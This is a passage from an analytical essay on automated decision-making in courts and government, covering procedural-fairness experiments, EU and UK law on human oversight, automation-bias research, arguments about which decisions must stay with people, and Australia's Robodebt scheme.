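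Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can reply that role reversal has value in itself. That leaves them defending the idea that only someone who knows what suffering is should decide to punish a person. Many people will find this convincing for a prison sentence, but it is less convincing for a dispute about a refund, where neither side needs a judge who knows what it is like to buy a faulty camera.

### Living under other people's discretion

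All these arguments assume that having a person in charge is good for the person judged. *Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram 2022) argues nearly the opposite. It starts from the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that freedom means not living at the mercy of someone else's will. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind at any time. Sparks and Jayaram think an official with wide discretion has a milder form of the same power. An automated system has no will of its own, so nobody has to please it or depend on its mood.

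One could object that the system transmits the will of the officials who installed it. Sparks and Jayaram reply that a law could equally transmit the will of legislators, yet we still think it better to live under general rules than case-by-case rulings. They also require that citizens have equal influence over the system, be able to contest its decisions, and accept that the factors it considers are relevant. A bank's private lending software would probably fail these conditions, and so would Louisiana's parole law, since Alexander had no way to contest his score.

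Ray Soileau's hearing shows how the two views conflict. The parole board member who blocked his release listened to him and gave reasons, as Tasioulas would want, but she could also keep him in prison without anyone else's agreement. Sparks and Jayaram admit that freedom and equality may require good relationships with those in power as well as an escape from bad ones. If so, a right to be heard by a person matters most when that person's power has firm limits.

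### Feeling fairly treated

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports a study of whether people would think a machine judge fair. In its stories, a man wanted a refund for a camera, bail on a drugs charge, or a short sentence for manslaughter, and he lost every time. Different participants read versions in which a person or an algorithm decided, with or without a hearing, and with reasoning that outsiders could or could not follow. The stories described both the person and the algorithm as highly competent.

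Participants thought the procedure fairer when a person decided. A hearing raised fairness ratings for both human and algorithmic judges, even though Smith's hearing before the algorithm consisted of speaking to a computer that transcribed his words. Participants rated an algorithm that offered a hearing or understandable reasoning about as fair as a human judge who offered less. An exploratory analysis suggested that they preferred human judges mainly because they expected them to be more accurate and thorough, and less because they doubted that a machine could understand Smith or give him a voice.

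Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, added versions in which a person reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and made the final decision. In two experiments with 7,651 participants, this removed the difference in perceived fairness, even when the person barely looked at the case. The difference disappeared among white and conservative participants but only narrowed among Black liberals. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, also found that people rated mixed decisions much like human ones. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which a nominal reviewer makes a flawed process look legitimate.

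A person can therefore feel fairly treated without being so, or feel unfairly treated by a judge who listened carefully. The feeling matters in practice, since people obey the law partly because they think it is fair. But a court that aimed only at the feeling could easily produce it by having someone sign decisions they had not examined.

The experiments neither confirm nor refute Tasioulas's claim, which is about what respect requires, not what people notice. But they weaken one piece of evidence for it. He quotes the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who has worked with offenders and says they want a human judge even if they know a human might make more mistakes. Tasioulas takes this as a sign of something truly valuable. If most people want a human judge because they expect greater accuracy, and are satisfied by a reviewer who barely looks, their preference is weak evidence about answerability.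 Dhami's offenders are better evidence for him because they set accuracy aside and had been through the courts themselves, whereas Chen's participants only read about somebody else.

The preference also varies between groups. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of surveys and experiments, describes a 2024 American study in which people generally preferred human judges, but members of racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than the majority did. This may be because people who expect human judges to be prejudiced see less advantage in having one.

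### What refusing machines would cost

Some of the people who would benefit from a machine judge currently have no judge at all. Tasioulas cites OECD research finding that only 46% of the world's population lives under the protection of the law, and backlogs of 30 million court cases in India and 100 million in Brazil. These figures come from Susskind's 2019 book and are out of date, but they give an idea of the scale. Somebody whose case never reaches a court gets no explanation, no answerable judge and no reciprocity.

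Suppose a court receives 10,000 small claims a year, and its judges can hear 2,000 of them and decide 95% correctly. They would make 1,900 correct decisions, while a machine that decided all the claims with 90% accuracy would make 9,000. Keeping the judges would give 2,000 claimants a decision that a person answers for and leave 8,000 with no decision. However, the machine would also make 1,000 mistakes, against the judges' 100. An unheard claim leaves things as they are, while a wrong judgment can take money from someone who owed nothing. Anyone who thinks a wrongful judgment is much worse than an unheard claim has a reason to be cautious about using the machine. The same caution applies in a criminal court, where a mistake can put an innocent person in prison.

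Volokh suggests starting with arbitration, in which the two sides agree to let someone other than a court settle their dispute. A consumer group and a business group could agree on a set of test cases and approve a program only if both accepted its results. *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It* (2025) argues for automated arbitration because it would be predictable, efficient and very cheap. Consent answers part of the standing argument, since people can choose to give up an answerable judge. But customers often accept arbitration without reading the terms, as John Smith may have done when he bought his camera.

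Machines could also decide small claims, with appeals going to a human judge. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) treats such appeals as an important safeguard when AI handles repetitive claims that people submit on digital forms. People who wanted a person to answer for their decision could appeal, and the rest would have a quick result. This would reduce the judges' backlog only if most people accepted the machine's decision.

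None of this conflicts with Tasioulas, who says that his arguments leave open whether AI may sometimes properly replace a judge. He expects the answer to vary with the kind of law, the values at stake and the resources available. For a refund claim that a court would otherwise take years to hear, the loss of an answerable judge seems worth accepting. For a prison sentence it does not, at least while the defendant could have a judge within a reasonable time.

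Wealth, rather than the kind of case, could decide who gets a human judge and who gets a machine. In Plato's account, slave doctors treated the slaves, which gave their masters a rest. A country could similarly send poor people's disputes to machines and keep its judges for those who can afford to wait. Giving everyone a free choice would not prevent this if the choice were between a machine tomorrow and a judge in six years, because a tenant who needs her deposit back to pay next month's rent cannot wait. A government could shorten the queue by paying for more judges, but as Tasioulas observes, it is harder to win votes for spending on courts than for spending on health or security.

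## Does a human reviewer keep judgement in an automated decision?

A court that cannot give everyone a judge might let a machine recommend a result and have a person approve it. In experiments by Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, people thought this was as fair as a purely human decision, even when the reviewer barely looked at the case. European lawmakers rely on a similar arrangement. How much human judgement this arrangement preserves depends on what reviewers do, which researchers have studied in courts, hospitals and recruitment.

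### What the law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

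The word "solely" seems to leave a loophole, since a company could pay somebody to approve whatever the computer recommends. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) narrowed that loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The case concerned a woman whom a lender had turned down after SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

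The Court held that the score could itself be the decision. The German court had found that banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the woman could not have demanded a full explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank could not have given her one, because lenders generally don't know how the score is calculated. The Court also read Article 22 as a ban in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains.

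Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, noted that the ruling rests on the finding about what banks do with low scores. Whether a decision is automated therefore depends on how people use a score, and the Court did not say how often a bank must depart from scores for its decisions to count as its own. Separate EU rules cover prisons, but the same reasoning would raise doubts about decisions in Catalonia, where the staff who check RisCanvi's risk ratings agree with them in at least 95% of cases.

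The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus package. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban. National governments were more cautious, and *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Barczentewicz, 2026) reports that their May 2026 draft kept the ban in principle. The Commission had argued that automating a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it, and the draft moved this point to a non-binding passage. The governments approved a negotiating position on 21 October, but The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reported that the European Parliament had yet to adopt its own. As of December 2026, the original Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling still apply.

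The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law with rules that took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions, provided they inform the people affected and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. For many decisions, this means a person gets involved only if an applicant asks after being refused. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The Act treats a decision as solely automated when there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, and lets ministers define that phrase further.

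Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets out what people overseeing "high-risk" AI systems must be able to do. These systems include ones that employers, lenders, schools and police forces use. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design them so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. If a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, two competent people must each confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Legislators can drop that requirement for policing, migration and asylum if they think it disproportionate, although a false match in those fields can deprive someone of their liberty.

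None of these high-risk rules apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but that summer the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The law firm Cooley says the main reason was that companies still lacked the technical standards they needed to demonstrate compliance. Cooley also gives August 2030 as the deadline for systems meant for public authorities, though the Council of the EU's *Timeline* lists only the two earlier dates.

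Even when Article 14 applies, it will require developers to make oversight possible, but it won't require overseers to catch errors. A legal analysis, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argues that the Act's focus on developers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias.

### What reviewers add

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials were free to depart from the computer's advice, and some required human involvement to be meaningful. Green concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He also thinks the policies do harm, because an agency can defend a flawed tool by pointing out that a person makes the final decision.

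Some of the best evidence about officials at work comes from bail decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied American judges who received an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. They compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved while releasing the same number of people. 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have when they overrode it, and most did no better than if they had chosen cases to override at random.

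The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that these judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and overreacted less to striking events. In Houston, Manchanda and colleagues found that magistrates' unusual rulings often reflected details missing from the court's data. Together, the two studies suggest that many judges have useful information the algorithm lacks, but that few use it well.

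The judges may have been weighing more than the risk of misconduct. Because the comparison held the number of releases constant, judges did not score worse for being lenient in general, but they could score worse for releasing a slightly riskier defendant because that defendant had a sick child at home. Such considerations might explain some of the overrides, but they seem less likely to explain why most judges' overrides looked random.

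The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. People working with AI did considerably better than people alone. But on average the combination did about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

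Combining people and AI helped when people alone were better than the AI. On a task of classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. People who are good at a task can probably also tell when the AI's advice is worth taking. Combinations lost accuracy when people chose between given options, and did better when people created something, such as a text or an image. However, only about a tenth of the results concerned creative tasks, and their average gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

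Most of these experiments predate today's models. If AI now outperforms people on more tasks, the conditions in which combining the two helped will be rarer, at least for the kind of decision a reviewer makes.

### Why reviewers go wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to overlook a problem because a machine did not flag it, or to follow a machine's wrong advice even though other evidence contradicts it. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated both errors in 1999 with students monitoring a simulated flight. Students with an imperfect computer aid made errors that students with only the ordinary instruments avoided.

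Expertise gives limited protection against wrong suggestions. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

Training in AI does not remove the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. All of them could consult a language model's advice on six written cases, but for half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors averaged 73%, against 85% for the rest, although they were free to ignore the advice.

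Reviewers can adopt an AI system's biases in the same way. Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people choose job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants picked white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. When the recommendations strongly favoured one group, participants followed them up to 90% of the time. An employer who added human reviewers to guard against a biased system would still have made biased decisions, now with human approval.

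Reviewers can also trust a system too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists the predictions of an AI system that was more accurate than most of them. The radiologists' average accuracy did not improve, because they gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own impressions. So a warning about automation bias, of the kind Article 14 envisages, could make some reviewers' decisions worse.

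A reviewer who sees the same file as the machine for a few minutes also has little chance of finding what it missed. The Houston magistrates, by contrast, had heard the lawyers on each side. Agreeing is usually less work, too, since an official can approve a recommendation with one click but has to explain a rejection. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this with 2,784 participants who checked an AI system's suggestions. Participants who had to correct each error they flagged engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it.

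People can also fail to give the machine the information it needs. Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked them to work out what was wrong and what to do. Language models that received the full descriptions named a relevant condition 95% of the time. People who consulted the same models named one less than 35% of the time, no better than people using their usual sources. Participants often left out details or failed to pick the right answer from those a model offered. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions.

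Avoiding blame gives reviewers another reason to agree with a recommendation. Albright (2023), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received an explicit recommendation in some cases and not in others. Recommendations of leniency made judges more lenient. Albright suggests that following a recommendation protects a judge from blame if the defendant goes on to commit a violent crime, while a judge who overrides a recommendation to detain has no such protection. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called the reverse problem the "moral crumple zone". The person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failures, despite having had little control over it, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

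### The reviewer's dilemma

Suppose a machine decides 1,000 yes-or-no cases and gets 900 right. A reviewer who always agrees leaves 900 correct decisions. One who overrides 20 decisions, 15 of them rightly, raises the total to 910. A more active reviewer might catch 60 of the machine's 100 mistakes, but if he overrides 200 decisions to do it, he also spoils 140 good ones and the total falls to 820. In general, if a reviewer overrides a share s of the decisions and is right in a share q of those overrides, the share of correct decisions changes by:

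s × (2q − 1)

Overriding therefore helps only if more than half of the overrides are right. A reviewer who overrode decisions at random would be right one time in ten, so a useful reviewer has to be very good at telling which decisions to doubt. As the machine becomes more accurate, this gets harder and the reviewer can improve the results less. If the machine were right in 980 of 1,000 cases, even a perfect reviewer could raise accuracy by only two percentage points.

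The formula counts every error equally, but a welfare office or a parole board need not. Let M be the harm of leaving a wrong decision in place, and V the harm of overriding a correct one. Overriding does more good than harm when q is greater than V / (M + V), which has the same form as the threshold for detaining a prisoner. If wrongly refusing a benefit is nine times as harmful as wrongly paying it, reversing refusals does more good than harm if more than one reversal in ten is right.

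This gives a reason to let people contest decisions, as Article 22 does, instead of having officials check all of them. Those who contest are mostly people the machine decided against, and they can bring facts it didn't have. But this kind of review doesn't help anyone who doesn't know a machine refused them, or who is too ill or too busy to complain.

A reviewer can also contribute more than accuracy. An official who reads each file, forms her own view and agrees with the machine 98% of the time can still explain every decision and take responsibility for it, which is all the standing argument requires. An outsider looking at the figures could not tell her from a colleague who approves everything unread. The SCHUFA ruling gives organisations an awkward incentive, because if near-constant agreement suggests that the score is the real decision, a bank can look better if its staff disagree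 more often, whether or not they are right.

### Other ways of using people

Green proposes that people exercise much of their judgement over the system as a whole rather than in individual cases. They would choose its goals and look for patterns in its results. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The agency could then go ahead only after public review and democratic approval.

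The evidence on this question consists mainly of examples. Doctors did very little to correct health software that underrated Black patients' needs, but Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault by comparing thousands of records. *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2022) proposes outside review modelled on judicial review, which could advise against measures that reflect unequal opportunity.

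Katyal also describes a case in which one person's complaint exposed a general fault. A 27-year-old woman in West Virginia with severe developmental disabilities received $130,000 from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. A contractor's secret algorithm cut this to $72,000, so she could no longer live in her family home. The court found that the system disclosed neither the factors it used nor any reasons specific to her.

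A public body that reviewed only patterns might never have heard from her. Manchanda and colleagues insist that people must always be available to correct wrong data and consider unusual circumstances, even if rules decide most cases. Reviewing patterns also depends on the institution wanting to find its mistakes. Despite complaints, Australia's government spent years running Robodebt, a scheme that automatically issued unlawful welfare debts.

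Another proposal is to let the machine decide the cases it is confident about and have people decide the rest. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that, given the mistakes radiologists made with AI advice, it would usually be best to give a case to the AI or to a radiologist alone, and seldom to a radiologist assisted by AI. In 2023, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues tested a system that learns when to rely on an AI's reading and when to defer to a doctor. On past British mammograms, the system reduced false alarms by 25% without missing more cancers.

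In MASAI, a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, an AI system scored each mammogram. One radiologist read the lower-risk images and two read the highest-risk ones, whereas the usual method has two radiologists read every image. In the 2025 results, radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual method, and did 44% less reading. The 2026 results showed that cancers appearing between screenings were no more common with AI. This is strong evidence that AI can direct experts' attention well, but a person still read every image, so the trial did not test leaving cases to AI alone.

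Dividing cases by the model's confidence also has a weakness that better models might not remove. A model can be confidently wrong about a man with a broken leg because its data doesn't show that the case is unusual. A case can also be hard even if the prediction is excellent. A parole tool might estimate with high confidence that a prisoner's risk is 30%, and would then not send the case to the board. But the board's judgement is most needed to decide whether 30% is too high. For parole, people would have to choose the cases by what is at stake. If staff saw only the hard cases, they might also lose the practice they get from easy ones.

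Little direct evidence supports the proposal that organisations must prove their oversight works, because few have had to. Methods for testing oversight do exist. Airports project images of weapons onto the X-rays of real luggage to see whether screeners notice, and a benefits agency could mix known errors into its reviewers' caseload, as Qazi and colleagues did with the doctors they studied. If the reviewers missed most of the planted errors, the agency could no longer cite their review as a safeguard.

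An auditor could take some of a reviewer's recent cases, hide the machine's explanation, and ask her why she decided as she did. This would show whether she can justify the decisions she approved, which planted errors would not show.

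## Which public decisions should stay in human hands?

If a machine denies a prisoner parole, she can object that no person is accountable to her for the decision. Other citizens may also object, because the state holds her in their name. Officials who jail, tax or deport people need legitimacy, meaning the right to make binding decisions, and a record of good decisions may not be enough to give it to them. If some public decisions are legitimate only when a person makes them, a government could not delegate them to machines, however good the machines became.

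### Rule by algorithm

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the Irish philosopher John Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean a system in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit how people can take part in them. Officials may still work in such a system. Danaher compares it to an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each new item to any shelf with room, so unrelated products sit side by side. The warehouse wastes less and works faster, and everyone understands why it is run this way, but workers can no longer find anything without the software's directions.

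Danaher argues that growing reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public administration. He says legitimate procedures must let citizens take part in them and understand them, and this reliance leaves less room for both. He models the argument on the philosopher David Estlund's discussion of rule by those who know best. If results alone made government legitimate, and some group reliably got better results, everyone else would have to hand power to that group. Estlund thinks citizens may refuse, because authority over them must rest on reasons they can understand and accept. Danaher thinks the same objection applies to algorithms that reliably get better results.

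A taxpayer might know that the revenue office uses software to pick out likely evaders without knowing which facts make someone look suspicious. Danaher thinks this is not enough, because citizens must be able to examine and criticise the factors that count against them, though they need not follow every calculation. Like Tasioulas, he worries about secrecy and unexplained results, but he also points out that engineers build new algorithms on top of old ones until no individual can follow the whole.

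Language models have removed part of the difficulty, since they can explain an official letter in plain words and answer questions about it, but their explanations may have little to do with what produced the decision. Danaher considered giving every citizen a personal AI assistant, but doubted that it would help, because people would depend on whoever built the assistant and might defer to it. He pointed out that top chess players did not make the best partners for chess computers, because they overruled the computer too often.

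Danaher does not want governments to give up algorithms. Revenue agencies are short of staff, and software that finds more tax evaders helps pay for public services. Software might also be less biased than officials. Danaher mentions, without endorsing it, the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's suggestion that privileged people may prefer human officials because they can rely on those officials' bias in their favour.

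The weakness of Danaher's argument is that he measures algorithms against an ideal that no government has met. Few citizens understood how a revenue office chose whom to audit even before it had computers. Danaher replies that relying on experts in this way was always a compromise, and that we should stop if we can. But he believes that both results and procedures contribute to legitimacy, so he has identified a loss that governments have to weigh against the benefits of algorithms, not a decision for which the loss is always too great.

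### The non-delegable core

In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) call the government decisions that should stay in human hands the "non-delegable core". A decision belongs to this core if it determines fundamental rights, exercises coercive power, has irreversible consequences, or requires moral judgement about circumstances that nobody can fully specify in advance. Their examples include bail, welfare and child protection. They argue that in these cases a person must be present "in the act of deciding", and that supervising from a distance or reviewing the results afterwards is not enough.

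Weizenbaum thought computers should not make certain decisions because they lack wisdom. Engin and colleagues argue from accountability instead, and leave open whether machines can decide as well as people. They argue that somebody must be responsible for using the state's power and face punishment or removal for misusing it. That person's authority must also come from the public, passed from voters to parliament, to a minister, and then to the official who decides. In their view, only people can have this relationship with one another, so if a machine makes the decision, nobody holds the authority that voters handed down.

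Engin and colleagues also describe a paradox in which officials find a system harder to second-guess as it improves, so the pressure to defer to it grows. An official who overrides a system that is right in 98% of cases will usually make things worse, which supports their argument. They conclude that better technology cannot relieve this pressure, and that governments have to design institutions that keep a person in charge.

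The paradox is a problem for them too. If an official who disagrees with the system would nearly always be wrong, requiring her to decide may either produce more mistakes or lead her to sign whatever the system recommends. Their best answer is probably that an official who reads each file can agree with the system and still be accountable for the decision. Reading each file takes time, which the government would have to pay for in every case in the core.

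The core is also very large if any one of the four features is enough. A speed camera that issues fines exercises coercive power, and so does software that adds a penalty to a late tax return, yet hardly anyone thinks an official should review each case. Engin and colleagues leave the exact boundaries in each field to later work. They also accept a looser arrangement for social media, where no single decision to remove a post matters much, but millions of them can narrow what the public can discuss. They ask for an institution that monitors the overall pattern and can correct it, rather than a person in every decision. That arrangement might seem to be enough for speeding fines too.

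### Objections to the core

Engin and colleagues reject the view that people make the decisions as long as they write the rules, whoever applies them. They argue that rules cannot settle decisions in the core in advance, so the people who wrote the rules never decided the cases that nobody foresaw. Aristotle gave the same reason for equity. The argument is convincing for parole, but less so for a late-tax penalty at a fixed rate, where the legislators foresaw the case and decided it. It therefore justifies keeping decisions that need moral judgement about particular circumstances in human hands, but not every coercive decision.

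Smuha (2026), in *AI, the Rule of Law, and Algorithmic Rule by Law*, gives a reason for caution even when the law looks definite. Programmers who turn a statute into software must choose between possible readings of its words. They make these choices centrally and in advance, whereas officials would have interpreted the law case by case and could have softened it where it was too harsh. A few contractors, rather than the legislature, may therefore end up writing the rules. Smuha warns of a "rule of coders", though she does not think every use of algorithms in government leads to it.

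Engin and colleagues say that having a second AI system check the first adds another link to the chain of authority without bringing it to a person. They are right that the second system would bear no more responsibility than the first. But it might catch mistakes, which matters a great deal to someone whose claim the first system wrongly refused. A minister could also answer for both systems, and the chain would then reach a person. So their objection succeeds only if someone so far from the case cannot really answer for it.

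Engin and colleagues think the strongest objection is that well-designed algorithms can be more consistent than officials, and easier to inspect and challenge. The American legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr, among others, have argued this. Engin and colleagues accept that these gains are real, but reply that the gains improve what a system does and do not settle who is responsible for it.

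The distinction is sound, but it does not prove that having a responsible person always matters more than equal treatment. An accountable person decided each of the American asylum cases, yet applicants' chances depended heavily on which judge they drew. Treating like cases alike is part of what gives a state the right to bind people, so legitimacy is a reason for equal treatment as well as for keeping a responsible person. Engin and colleagues show that somebody must be responsible, but they would also need to show that no gain in equal treatment could make up for losing that person.

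### Answering without deciding

A government could name an official who answers for an automated system without deciding each case. Engin and colleagues describe a precedent in the older style of government, where a minister was personally responsible for every decision made under their authority, and parliament could question and remove the minister. Ministers did not read every file their clerks handled, and it is not obvious why they could not answer for decisions made by software in the same way.

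Engin and colleagues worry that no one would be held responsible, since the designers, buyers, operators and overseers of a system would all blame one another. A law could address this by naming one responsible person before the system starts work. But clerks also helped the minister, because any of them could notice that a rule was producing absurd results and could complain, refuse or tell a court what had happened. Developers might build software that reports such problems, but the minister would have to want it and pay attention to it.

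A minister also answers mainly to voters, most of whom may never claim a given benefit. Katyal's proposal for outside review of algorithms draws on the American legal scholar John Hart Ely, who argued that courts should protect minorities whose interests the political process ignores. If she is right, people who lose out need a court that can hear them, as well as a named minister. Even that may not be enough, since Australia had ministers, courts and an ombudsman when it automated its welfare debts.

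### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to look for people it had overpaid in benefits. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave income over longer periods, often a whole year. The scheme divided that income evenly across the fortnights.

Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights. Her income for the year was A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The scheme would treat her as having earned A$1,000 in each fortnight for which she had truthfully reported no income. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the scheme would calculate that she had been overpaid A$450 a fortnight and ask her to pay back A$5,850, although she owed nothing. Averaging is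 reliable only for people who earn about the same every fortnight, and many people on benefits do not.

The scheme's pilot in early 2015 was one of several versions. Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, includes "manual intervention" in its name for an early one. Engin and colleagues recount that the government removed human review of the debt notices over time. According to the Australian Government's response to the later inquiry, the scheme carried out 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 under the two versions that followed.

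A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported on the Robodebt scheme in July 2023. It found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the Social Security Act's rules for calculating income, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), a summary by the financial regulator APRA. *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, an article in the lawyers' journal LSJ, quotes the commission's verdict that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal" and that people "were traumatised on the off chance they might owe money". Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income did not comply with the legislation. The commission linked at least three suicides to the scheme.

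TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* reports that in 2020 the government agreed to a settlement covering more than A$720 million in debts it had unlawfully claimed, A$400 million in unlawful demands, and A$112 million in compensation. The claimants appealed after the royal commission uncovered new evidence. In June 2026 a judge approved a further A$475 million for about 125,000 people, bringing the total cost to more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

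Robodebt is a poor example of the pressure to defer to capable systems, though Engin and colleagues use it as one. The scheme did a single crude calculation, and nobody had reason to think it too sophisticated to question. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer, Raymond Sun, pointing out that it was not technically AI. Officials kept it going despite legal advice, so their failure was not excessive deference to a machine.

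Delegation itself does not seem to have been the wrong, because every demand based on the averaging would still have been unlawful if clerks had done it by hand. Something like this may have happened on a smaller scale. Scott Morrison was the social services minister when the cabinet approved the scheme, and later became prime minister. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) says that a later investigation supported his evidence about a "longstanding practice of income averaging". He has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because the method is simple.

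Software that used each person's true fortnightly earnings and claimed only what the law allowed would have avoided nearly everything the royal commission condemned, though Engin and colleagues would still object to it because demanding money is coercive. The economist Nataliya Ilyushina, quoted in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, blames a human "lack of judgement" about what the machine could do. The case is therefore strong evidence against automating an unlawful calculation, but weak evidence against letting a lawful and accurate system send out debts.

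Automation made the injustice much larger and harder to stop. A clerk who compared a payslip with the claim would have seen that the two did not match, but the government removed that step and, with it, the people best placed to notice. It is less certain that anyone would have listened to them, given what happened to the legal advice.

### Who answered for Robodebt?

Ministers were formally responsible for Robodebt throughout, so the scheme tests the idea that a minister can answer for an automated system. The Australian Government's response says that ministers of the previous government "bear ultimate responsibility". It also reports serious failings in the public service and in the institutions that should have stopped the scheme.

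Very little happened to any of them individually. The royal commission referred six people to Australia's anti-corruption body, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that two officials engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell intentionally misled another department in 2015 while officials were preparing the proposal for cabinet, and in 2017 Serena Wilson intentionally misled the ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four, including Morrison, of corruption. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution because key admissions they made to its investigators would be inadmissible in a criminal court.

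Being cleared of corruption is different from being held to account for a scheme, and the anti-corruption body did not set out to re-examine the scheme as a whole. Voters could hold Morrison's government to account at the 2022 election, which it lost to a party that had promised the royal commission, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. But voters weigh many issues in an election, and this one came about three years after the scheme ended. The compensation came from taxpayers rather than from ministers.

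This suggests that making a named minister responsible for a system is not enough, because she can't correct it if the officials below her hide what it does. It also suggests that having people involved is not enough, since officials filled every post between the software and the cabinet, and two of them deliberately misled colleagues or investigators.

The royal commission's proposals would help with that. It asked for a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, a clear way for anyone affected to seek review, and public information about where the government uses automated decisions. The government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle. In March 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, was still calling for stronger regulation (*NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*, 2026).

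### Drawing a narrower line

The four features identify a more defensible core of decisions if governments do not treat any one of them as sufficient. The case for involving a person in every decision is strongest where nobody can say in advance everything that would justify the decision and a wrong one would do grave or lasting harm. Parole, removing a child from its parents, and sending a refugee home all meet both conditions. A named official could answer for a system that issues speeding fines or calculates tax, provided that the rules are lawful and people can have a person check the facts before they have to pay.

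On this view, software can settle some welfare questions, but others may need a person. How much somebody earned in a fortnight is a question of fact that software with the right records can answer. Whether two people who share a flat are living as a couple, which can affect what they receive, may need somebody to listen to them. Engin and colleagues, who list welfare decisions in the core without dividing them up, would probably think this leaves too much to software.

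The outcome of a decision also matters. Someone who qualifies for a benefit loses nothing if software grants it without their meeting an official. A welfare office could therefore let software approve clear claims and send the rest to staff, who would then have more time for each. This would not work for parole, because releasing a prisoner can put other people at risk, and they too are entitled to ask who decided.

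### Albania's AI minister

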